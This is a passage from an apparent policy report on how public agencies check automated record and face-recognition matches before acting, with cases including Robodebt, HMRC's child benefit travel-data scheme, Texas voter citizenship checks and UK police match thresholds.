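Police also want bigger watchlists. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, Ben Russell, who leads national police work on face recognition, says forces should share a national list of serious offenders. At a football match between teams from London and Manchester, he says, London's list alone would miss people wanted in Manchester. He would not add names from Devon or Scotland to that deployment, which is sensible because those names would bring more false alerts but probably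 few arrests.

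## Verifying matches between people and files in public agencies

Someone whose benefit claim matches a flight booking may not know about the match until the payments stop, whereas someone police stop in the street can at least show a passport. The agency therefore has to check the match against its own files, then ask the person about it before acting.

### How software links two records

Linking records is easy when both files contain the same reliable number for each person. Often one file has no such number, or a clerk has mistyped it, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses instead.

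Exact matching links two records only if the chosen fields are identical, so it misses a Catherine whom another office recorded as Katherine. Approximate matching allows for such differences by scoring each pair of records. Agreement on a field adds points according to how much more common that agreement is between records of the same person than between records of different people. A shared rare surname therefore adds a lot, and a shared sex adds almost nothing. Disagreement on a field subtracts points. As with face matching, whoever runs the system sets the threshold for a match.

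The software can make two kinds of error. It can merge two people's records, which may give one of them the other's debts, arrest warrant or date of death. It can also fail to link records that belong to the same person. A stricter matching threshold makes the first error less common but the second more common.

Splitting one person's records can cause harm when an agency draws conclusions from a record it cannot find. Suppose a mother flies to Spain under her full name and comes home on a ticket that leaves out her second surname. Exact matching finds only the outward flight, so she appears to have emigrated.

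A name and birth date together seem unique, but in a large population they often are not. Take 18 million people, roughly the number registered to vote in Texas, and suppose that their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. If n of them have the same name, the expected number of pairs who also share a birth date is:

expected pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ (2 × 21,900)

| People with the name | Expected pairs with the same birth date | Chance that a given holder shares a birth date with another |
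|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | About 2,280 | 37% |

If 1,000 people had each name, about 800,000 of the 18 million people would share both their name and birth date with someone else. As in a face search, the risk is greatest when the person an agency wants is not in the second file.

### Guillermo Ibarrola and the wrong identity number

An identity number distinguishes people who share a name, but an error in the number can identify the wrong person. In 2019 police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at a railway station in Buenos Aires for an armed robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city 600 kilometres away where he had never been. By his account in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023), somebody had entered his identity number in the national wanted list instead of the number of a slightly older man with the same name. He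 spent six days in custody before a prosecutor noticed the error.

The live face recognition camera that picked out Ibarrola had worked correctly. The wanted list contained no photographs. Officials told a judge who inspected the system that every morning the city's software sent the identity number from each new entry to the national population registry and received a photograph in return. Ibarrola's face therefore matched the photograph and his identity card matched the number, so an officer who compared them could only confirm the mistake.

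Officials also told the judge that, before detaining anyone, police consulted the court that wanted the person. That would not have helped if police asked only whether the warrant for Guillermo Ibarrola was still valid, because it was. Somebody had to compare the detained man's birth date with the robber's. Marval's *News in the Facial Recognition System* says Argentine law already required courts to send the wanted person's name, birth date and identity number to the register, and it blames the errors on courts that failed to do so.

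The Buenos Aires ombudsman investigated mistaken detentions and found that the identity number was wrong in most of them, according to the court ruling *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (Juzgado Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, 2022). In May 2019 police stopped one man over a warrant for somebody with a different surname. The software could have caught that error by comparing the name on the list with the name in the population registry. The authorities sent out corrections, but the man's number was still on the list in November. Another man said that police had detained him twice because of an error in the list.

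City officials counted at least 140 other database errors that led to police checks or arrests before the system was switched off during the lockdown of March 2020. Later that year the register's managers removed old and faulty entries, cutting the list from 46,000 records to 33,000. The city argued that the mistakes came from the list and not from its face recognition system. The court rejected this defence because the city had chosen to stop people based on that list, and it ruled the system unconstitutional, as The Japan Times (2024) reports.

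### When the match is right and the conclusion is wrong

An agency can correctly match two accurate records to the same person and still draw a conclusion that the records don't support. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

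Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging those earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 on benefits, so the claimant appears to have hidden A$13,000. The claimant owes no debt, even though the tax figure is correct and belongs to the right person.

The missing check was a comparison with payslips or employers' records for the fortnights in question, which staff had previously often got from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to produce these records, sometimes years later, and the department used their average income if they did not. In 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt calculated this way was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed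 from about 433,000 people.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. From October 2013 its software compared claims with wages reported by employers. According to the claimants' case, which a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software spread a person's earnings across a whole quarter even if they had worked for only part of it. If the figures conflicted, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission.

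The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. A person reading the file could have seen when the job ended. Fraud also requires intent, which a wage record cannot show.

### The employment check that Britain's tax authority dropped

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but many do not tell HMRC. In 2024 HMRC began using Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

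The records, which had known gaps, came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or train, or across the land border into Northern Ireland, seemed never to have returned.

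In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. If they found any, they dropped the case without contacting anybody. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved this check to the end of the enquiry, after it had stopped the payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces the change to a workshop that May. HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use, and it thought the check was too complicated for temporary staff.

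HMRC's explanations to Parliament were less clear. One answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, described the check as "inadvertently omitted". A later answer, published by UK Parliament (2025), said HMRC had excluded it to "streamline the process". The workshop supports the later answer.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First roll-out, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
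| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | None | 628 (3%) |

HMRC had stopped payments to 14,156 families who it later accepted were eligible or still working in Britain. Running the payroll check first could have spared 5,327 of them, or 38 per cent. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, nearly as many as the 9,010 who turned out to be ineligible. Many parents have no PAYE record because they are self-employed or do not work, so HMRC also needed to ask them before stopping their payments.

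The two columns are not directly comparable. The roll-out used five years of travel data instead of 12 months, a change that HMRC noticed only after the roll-out had begun. In the roll-out, people could also confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through.

The count of ineligible families may also be too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. Some may have been eligible but missed the letter or given up on the form. HMRC counted about 9,600 ineligible families in March 2026. By April the count was 9,010, and HMRC had reopened 507 cases it had first decided against the claimant.

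Early figures made the scheme look much more accurate than it was. By the end of October 2025, HMRC had confirmed that about 15 per cent of the suspended claimants were eligible, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The final figure was 59 per cent. An agency that counts only the mistakes people have already proved will underestimate its error rate, especially in the first few weeks.

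### Citizenship checks on American voters

US states have had a similar problem with SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status. Agencies long used it mainly to decide whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration let states, for free, upload voter records in bulk and search by Social Security number. Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through the system and in October sent its counties the names of 2,724 "potential noncitizens".

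That is about one voter in 6,600. When so few people are flagged, even a very small error rate matters. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 20,000, 900 of the 2,724 names would belong to citizens.

Often the record belongs to the right person but is out of date. Someone who registered with the government as an immigrant and later became a citizen may still be listed as an immigrant in one database. Texas already knew about this problem, since The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that many people flagged in the state's earlier checks turned out to be naturalised citizens.

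Texas also had a second source in its Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences and registers voters. The department requires proof of citizenship, such as a passport, and keeps a copy. The state did not initially compare the flagged names with those files, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Counties began doing so themselves, and officials in 11 of them found at least 218 flagged voters who had registered through the department, as The Fulcrum reports. Registering there is not proof in itself, because a clerk may have failed to ask for the document, but the file should settle the question of citizenship. It was not until May 2026 that an official said the state was checking all 2,724 names, according to Votebeat (2026).

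The state can fairly say that it did not treat a SAVE result as proof. Its spokeswoman, Alicia Pierce, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that a county could remove a voter without further investigation if it had a "strong" match, such as a confirmed death record, but had to treat SAVE results as "weak" matches and investigate them. KERA News (2025) reports that voters then had 30 days to prove their citizenship, and that those who lost their registration could get it back by showing proof, even at a polling place. When counties found citizens on the list, Pierce said this showed that the process was "working exactly as it should".

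But the process also removed people who had already given the state proof of citizenship. Texas later told counties to reinstate some of them immediately, according to The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens on Voter Rolls*. By February 2026 reporters had found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 counties, including all three flagged in Duval County, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Those 87 are 3 per cent of the list, but the true share is higher if the list included other citizens nobody had yet identified. A voter who ignores the letter loses their registration without anyone establishing whether they are a citizen.

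Missouri officials told local clerks to temporarily bar voters flagged as noncitizens from casting ballots, and hundreds of those voters turned out to be citizens, according to a ProPublica and Texas Tribune investigation, *SAVE Tool Keeps Mistakenly Flagging Voters as Noncitizens, Sparking Confusion for States* (2026).

### What an agency should do before it acts

An agency should first check the match against a second data source, chosen by asking how an innocent person could have ended up on the list. If the travel data might miss a return journey, payroll records can show that the person is back at work. If an immigration record might predate a citizenship ceremony, a passport on file can correct it. The second source has to be independent of the first. The software had fetched Ibarrola's photograph using the wrong number, so the photograph only appeared to be extra evidence against him.

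Someone with the authority to close the case should then read what is left. They should check whether the names and birth dates agree across the files, whether each record is current, and whether the sequence of events makes sense. A careful reader could have spotted that HMRC's list included claims for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

Having a person take the final action is not enough to verify a match. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, because its staff always opened enquiries and suspended payments manually. But the staff did not have the results of the payroll check when they did this.

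The next step is to write to the person. The letter should identify the record that caused the concern, explain what the agency thinks the record means, and list the documents that would settle the question. "Our records show that you flew to Malaga on 3 May and did not return" is easy to answer. HMRC instead sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions. It had not tested the form or asked its own customer service specialists to help design it.

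The person also needs enough time to find the documents. If the letter goes unanswered, the agency should try a phone call or text message, because someone who doesn't reply may have moved abroad or just to the next street.

Until that time is up, the person should keep the payment or the vote. HMRC adopted this rule when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. It restored the payroll check, excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and gave everyone at least a month to answer before it suspended payments. It began with only 50 new cases a week so staff could find problems before they affected thousands of families.

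For someone facing arrest, the delay has to be much shorter. Police cannot send a letter to someone wanted for robbery and wait a month, but they can compare the birth date in the court file with the one on his identity card before jailing him.

### Whether acting first is worth it

Agencies have a serious case for stopping payments at once. Child benefit fraud and error cost an estimated £270 million in 2024-25, and money sent to a family that has left the country may be hard to recover. People also have more reason to answer a letter when their payments have stopped. HMRC argued that its approach was fairer than making every claimant regularly reconfirm their eligibility. In the pilot, 61 per cent of the people it wrote to were ineligible, which HMRC took as support for immediate suspension.

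At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If all 9,010 ineligible families had two children, giving a month's notice would have cost about £1.8 million in extra payments. That is about 3 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first roll-out saved, and the cost would have been lower if HMRC had recovered some of the money.

Against this, an agency has to set the harm to eligible people. Acting first is worthwhile only if:

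ineligible people × cost of waiting for each > eligible people × harm of a wrong suspension to each

In the roll-out there were 9,010 ineligible families and 14,156 eligible ones. If waiting costs £195 for each ineligible family, acting first is justified only if a wrong suspension does less than about £124 of harm. The pilot contacted 2,245 ineligible people and 1,411 eligible ones, and with those figures the limit rises to about £310.

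HMRC's case was therefore reasonable for the pilot if most families could manage without the money for a few weeks, but it was much weaker for the roll-out. Some parents reported losing income suddenly, receiving repayment demands and struggling to collect bank statements and medical records. HMRC also had to pay for handling more than 22,500 calls. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, but that is a poor measure of the harm because people had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation.

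Acting first would be the better choice if the payments were large, the money was likely to disappear and very few of the matches were wrong. A confirmed death record can meet these conditions if somebody has checked that it belongs to the right person.

Taking away a vote before checking is much harder to justify. A state may worry that a noncitizen will vote before it finishes its enquiries, and a counted ballot is hard to remove. But the state can let a flagged voter cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count only if the person turns out to be eligible. HMRC can pay a family arrears, but a citizen whom a clerk wrongly turns away cannot vote once the election is over.

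## How funding, contracts and demand for results affect checking

HMRC's own papers show that it dropped its payroll check partly because it could not get enough experienced staff. Agencies seldom leave such a clear explanation. In most of the wrongful arrests, police skipped a check that would have taken minutes, but nobody has established whether they were short of staff, under pressure to make an arrest or sure they had the right person. The best evidence from policing that demand for results weakened a safeguard comes from a dispute over the match threshold on Britain's national database.

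### The dispute over Britain's threshold

British police forces search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. After an update in 2021, Home Office tests found that the software returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. Wilding and Boffey describe those tests and the internal police documents behind the later dispute in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

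In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned independent testing, alongside work to significantly increase the number of searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The gallery had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

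With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The problem was false candidates in searches for people who were not in the gallery. The last four columns of the table give the share of these searches that returned one.

| Threshold | Right person found | Everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
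| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a setting of 0.80, the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for white women, a ratio of almost 100. That ratio is imprecise because the software made few errors on white women, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 5.3 per cent for Asian men. People under 42 had higher rates than older people.

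A false match can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the gallery. The laboratory estimated which groups the false top candidates would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the false top candidates, although they account for about 1 per cent of arrests among the groups tested. White men would make up 29 per cent, although they account for 69 per cent of arrests. The real figure for Black women is probably lower, because the test gallery held as many Black women as white men and a real custody gallery does not.

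The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. The Home Office *Summary* reports that the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police were working in the range where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of nearly one in ten for Black women.

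Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its order. The stricter setting lasted only weeks, though accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, while the police inspectorate's account, in Biometric Update, places both the notice to chief constables and the reversal in November 2024.

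Most cases lack this kind of documentary evidence. In its papers, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold reduced the bias and identifies the threshold's "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" as the problem. The papers don't show that ministers or a budget forced the decision.

The figures also do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In 25,000 searches, a fall from 56 to 14 per cent in the share returning possible matches would remove 10,500 sets of them. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about seven in every 100 true matches, so if crime images were that clear, most of the lost leads would have been false. But crime images are less clear, true matches on them score lower, and the inspectorate says that successful matches fell too. The council could have found out by checking how cases ended for a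 few hundred searches that returned a possible match only at the lower threshold.

Police were reasonably worried about missing offenders, but the lower threshold gives reviewers more false candidates to judge, disproportionately from some groups. Although trained people review every match, as police could point out, they tend to accept some close lookalikes. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

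The council could also have kept the higher threshold for ordinary searches and let a senior officer approve a lower one for a serious offence, with extra review. Similarly, South Wales Police staff may lower the threshold for live cameras only "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says that the ICO had heard of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. If the ICO had known in September 2024, it could have questioned the reversal while it was happening.

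Since then police have reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office has asked for the inspection that reported in November 2026 and has chosen replacement software from Idemia. In December 2025 it expected to start using the software in 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* now reports that police will get it in 2027. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Forces had told the council by November 2025 that they knew of no such arrests, but Alvi Choudhury's case became public the following year.

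Upgrading the old software might have helped sooner. Police were still running a 2020 version, although Cognitec had since released several upgrades that it says improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but in NIST's tests the false match rate of its submissions for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent between 2018 and 2024. Police may not have upgraded because of the cost, or because their contract did not include it, but this is a guess.

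### What the money pays for

In April 2026 Britain's Home Office announced £115 million for Police.AI, a centre meant to help every force in England and Wales adopt AI tools quickly and responsibly, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Ministers also plan to increase the number of vans with live face recognition cameras from 10 to 50.

Neither announcement includes a commitment to a specific number of reviewers. Police.AI belongs to the College of Policing, which also trains users of the national database, so some of the money may reach training. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training in face recognition in the past year, Biometric Update reports. Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered, so the true share could be higher or lower. Seven forces had also not appointed anyone to audit their searches, according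 to LBC.

Spending on cameras does not guarantee results either. The trial at London railway stations, which produced one false alert, cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, Biometric Update reports. Assuming a reviewer costs £50,000 a year, including pension and overheads, the same sum would have paid for six reviewers for a year. A trial can be worth its cost if it stops a force from buying something useless, but London is expanding its use of the cameras despite these results.

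In the United States, local police can buy face recognition software with federal money, including Byrne grants, the main federal grants for local criminal justice. They can also spend these grants on staff and training, and in recent years the Justice Department has required anyone who buys face recognition with them to have a policy on responsible use. A police chief can therefore use the grants to pay reviewers, but this leaves less money for equipment.

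Immigration enforcement has much more money. The budget law of July 2025 gave ICE about $75 billion over several years. About $45 billion of that was for detention, and the rest was for enforcement, including recruitment, training and information technology. Congress reserved none of it for reviewing face matches or auditing mistakes. No public record shows that the money caused the careless use of phone searches in the street. The instruction to treat a match as "definitive", if officials described it correctly, was a decision about evidence and would have been wrong whatever the agency's budget.

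Ottawa's police have planned their purchase more carefully. They are joining a face recognition network that police in three regions of southern Ontario already use. According to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026), installation will cost CA$472,631 and annual maintenance will rise from CA$155,000 in 2027 to CA$161,477 in 2031, about CA$1.26 million in total. Before the launch, the force will carry out a privacy assessment, write procedures and train staff. Several trained analysts are to review possible matches independently, and only five analysts will have access to the software.

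Even here, the CA$1.26 million covers only installation and maintenance. The force may pay the analysts' wages from its ordinary budget. But a contract covers the software, while existing staff have to find the hours for checking. Those hours are easier to cut because nobody has to cancel a contract to do so.

### Searching before anyone has written the rules

Officers can also start searching before their agency has decided to buy anything. Clearview AI built much of its early business by offering free trials to individual officers. In 2021 BuzzFeed News reported that people at more than 1,800 public bodies in the United States had used or tried the software by February 2020, and that some of their superiors had not known. A chief who doesn't know that officers are running searches cannot train them, set a minimum image quality or require a second reviewer.

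The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same problem in federal law enforcement. It reported in 2021 that 14 agencies used face recognition systems belonging to states, cities or companies, and that 13 of them did not track which systems their employees used. One agency told the auditors that its staff used no such systems, then polled its employees and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

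A second GAO report, in September 2023, covered seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments, including the FBI. All seven began using commercial or non-profit face search services without requiring training, and they ran about 60,000 searches that way. By April 2023, only two had introduced a training requirement. The FBI recommended training for one service, but only ten of the 196 staff who had used the service completed the course.

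Some of the people who ran those searches may have had training elsewhere, and the auditors did not trace any wrongful arrest to them. Training may not make much difference to accuracy, since experiments on reviewers suggest that talent matters more than a short course. But the figures do show that when an agency makes training optional, some people run searches without taking it.

What an agency tells auditors can also go out of date quickly. The US tax agency's criminal investigation branch told the GAO it had no plans to use an outside face recognition provider. Less than two years later it signed a $63,000 subscription to Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters*. Plans can change for good reasons, but an auditor who relied on the branch's statement would have had no reason to look for training or a policy.

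Police can also use face recognition without buying it, by relying on another agency's system. Fargo had no software and no written policy on face recognition, but it could still use West Fargo's match. In Britain, Privacy International's *Revealed* reports that police have been searching passport and immigration databases. In October 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, said that the Home Office would ask forces to search the passport database for "crime generally". The Home Office has since denied that police are searching it for those purposes. If they did, many people who have never been arrested would become possible candidates in ordinary investigations, without any force having bought or debated a new system.

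Police can also have official access to a tool before they have rules for using it. They have been able to search the national database for faces since 2013. Yet when the ICO audited Greater Manchester Police between June 2025 and March 2026, the force had no policy for those searches and had not defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The force had better controls on live facial recognition cameras, which are much newer and more controversial.

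### Randal Reid and the cost of a name

The arrest of Randal Quran Reid shows that a subscription to a face recognition service does not ensure that police disclose a match or check it adequately. In 2022 somebody used a stolen credit card to buy designer handbags in the suburbs of New Orleans. A detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, obtained a warrant for Reid, who lived in Georgia. The detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition. Police in Georgia arrested Reid that November, and he spent six days in jail. His lawyer said that the sheriff's office withdrew the warrant after noticing differences such as a mole on Reid's face.

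The New York Times reported in 2023 that the sheriff's office paid Clearview $25,000 a year under a contract. Clearview warns customers that they must verify its results. That advice is correct, but it also means that Clearview supplies the name while the customer does the checking and takes most of the blame for a mistake.

A company has some good reasons for this division. Clearview cannot call a suspect or ask for his time cards, and it doesn't know what other evidence police have. But it can see whether a customer's accounts belong to people who have completed training, and it could withhold results until the user has recorded why the image is good enough to search. The company can issue a warning at no cost, whether or not the buyer employs anyone who can follow it.

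A sheriff can pay $25,000 a year for a tool that produces names in seconds, while a trained analyst would cost several times as much. A small agency that buys the tool but doesn't hire an analyst saves money only if other people bear the consequences of its mistakes, as Reid did when he spent six days in jail.

### How many reviewers 25,000 searches need

British police make about 25,000 searches of the national database a month. Suppose that two reviewers examine the results of each search and spend 20 minutes each, which is an assumption, since nobody has established how long a proper review takes. The work adds up to:

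25,000 searches × 2 reviewers × 20 minutes = 1,000,000 minutes, or about 16,700 hours a month

If a full-time reviewer works 150 hours a month, the country needs 111 reviewers. At £50,000 each, they would cost about £5.6 million a year, or 5 per cent of the money for Police.AI.

If the government paid for only 30 reviewers, they would have 270,000 minutes a month, or 10.8 minutes per search. If two reviewers checked each search, each would get 5.4 minutes. That is more than the few seconds people had in the laboratory experiments, but a reviewer has to assess the image, compare the faces part by part and write down the differences. With 50 candidates, 5.4 minutes allows about six seconds per face, with no time left for notes.

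The match threshold affects the amount of work as much as the budget does, because staff have nothing to compare when a search returns no candidates. The next table uses the shares from the British dispute.

| Searches to review each month | Staff needed for two 20-minute reviews | Time for each reviewer with 30 staff |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 111 | 5.4 minutes |
| 14,000, if 56% return a possible match | 62 | 9.6 minutes |
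| 3,500, if 14% return a possible match | 16 | The full 20 minutes, with staff to spare |

The chiefs' council therefore quadrupled the number of results that needed checking when it returned to the lower threshold. A force that wants the extra leads should pay for extra reviewers at the same time. Otherwise, its reviewers will have more false candidates to reject and less time for each one. The investigators who receive the names will also need more time to look for alibis and independent evidence.

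A manager with 30 reviewers and 14,000 results could assign one reviewer to each search, with 19 minutes to check it. The manager could instead give two reviewers the full 20 minutes each but handle only 6,750 searches, starting with the most serious offences, and refuse or delay the rest. Another option is to reject more poor images before the search. These choices all have drawbacks, but they are visible, so people can object to them. The worst choice is to keep the rule of two reviewers and let each of them hurry, because nobody who reads the file will know that the check has become weaker.

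### The police case for speed

Police have good reasons for wanting names quickly. A burglar may strike again, a violent partner may return, and shops record over their video. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying somebody took around 14 days without facial recognition software and typically minutes with it. It also describes how Craig Walters followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched for him using video that included footage from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021.

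The inspectorate accepts part of this case. In the HMICFRS notice, inspector Kathryn Stone says officers no longer have to compare thousands of images by hand and can get results in seconds. The inspectorate had earlier urged forces to search more often. But its inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the searches, according to Biometric Update. A faster identification is useful only if it is correct and helps an investigation, and comparing 14 days with a few minutes doesn't measure either of those things.

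Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, argues that police forces should spend more on people. He founded the Met's unit of super-recognisers, so he is defending his own idea, but he supports it with figures from a freedom of information request. The Met received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects in the year to March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. According to New Statesman, software made 2,126 of these identifications and people made the other 80 per cent.

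The figures show that the force still depends on people to identify suspects. They don't show how many of the identifications were correct, or whether another £1 million would be better spent on staff than on software. The better use of the money depends on how many hours each identification took and whether the software named people whom nobody would have recognised. Software that handles a fifth of the cases much faster than staff could may be very good value.

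Checking takes much less time than the software saves. If a search cuts the work from 14 days to five minutes, two 20-minute reviews bring the total to 45 minutes, which is still more than 400 times faster. The delay comes from waiting for a reviewer to become free. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to employ enough reviewers, with somebody on call at night for a kidnapping or a violent suspect at large. It does little to justify skipping the review in a bank fraud case that police have been investigating for months.

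### Contract terms that protect checking

Essex Police's use of live facial recognition shows why a force should test its own system. The force said it would set its cameras' threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups fairly, but that figure came from tests of NEC's software, while Essex used software from the Israeli company Corsight. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that critics accused the force of repeating the supplier's misleading claims that the product was unbiased. The force last used the cameras in August 2025, then paused their use to work on the software and its own procedures.

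Later tests of the right product gave very different results depending on where they took place. The National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight's software recognised 89 per cent of people on a watchlist. When Cambridge University researchers sent paid actors past the cameras in Essex, the system recognised only 50.7 per cent at the force's usual threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have expected the system to miss about one wanted person in nine, but in the Essex test it missed about half of the people it should have recognised.

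An agency has the most power to demand better information before it signs. The contract should include these terms:

- The agency tests the software on its own images, with its own reviewers, before it pays in full. The test should count the false matches that reviewers accept, because some programs make errors that people find harder to spot. The Home Office did part of this when it chose Idemia, by running bidders' software in its own test environment, according to its *Summary* of that purchase.
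- The supplier provides upgrades, and the agency repeats the test after each one before relying on the old threshold. New South Wales Police used a Cognitec program that it had licensed in 2011 and never updated.
- Each side reports false matches to the other, and the supplier tells every customer about an error or bias that could affect them.
- The system logs the original image, the user, the reason for the search, the threshold, every candidate and each reviewer's answer. The agency owns the logs and can keep them after the contract ends, so that defence lawyers and auditors can see them.
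- Nobody gets an account, including on a free trial, until a named manager has approved it and the user has completed training.
- The agency can suspend searches at once, without a penalty, if it finds an unexplained error. A force that has to keep paying the full fee will find it harder to stop.
- The supplier's payment does not depend on the number of matches, arrests or stopped payments.

The last term prevents a supplier from earning more by lowering the threshold. A flat yearly fee, like the one in Jefferson Parish, avoids that problem but makes every additional search free to the agency, even though reviewing each result still takes staff time. The agency should set its own monthly limit on searches, based on how many its reviewers can check properly, and raise it only when it hires more reviewers.

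## Written rules for review, and audits that show whether it works

Detroit police already had a written rule against relying on a face match alone when they arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. The city's Board of Police Commissioners had approved the policy in 2019. BridgeDetroit reports that it allowed searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, and let detectives use a match only as a lead. Officers who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

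The department says in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that its earlier policy included three independent sign-offs. But the checks BridgeDetroit describes covered the match itself, and nobody had to sign a statement of what other evidence linked the suspect to the crime. The police chief blamed the way the detective handled the line-up. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, the detective knew that no witness had described the carjacker as pregnant, and did not go back to ask the witnesses about it.

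### Why "lead only" rules fail

Under a "lead only" rule, a match alone is not enough for an arrest, but detectives don't have to show that they have other evidence. A detective with a match and a witness's pick from a line-up can believe he has followed the rule, as the detective in Robert Williams's case did. His supervisor sees two items in the file and may believe it too. This helps explain why most of the departments that the Washington Post found making arrests without independent evidence were breaking their own policies.

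A warning on a printout has the same weakness, because the file looks the same whether the detective heeded it or ignored it. In the Cleveland murder case, Clearview printed a warning on every page of the results, and the detective left it out of his affidavit.

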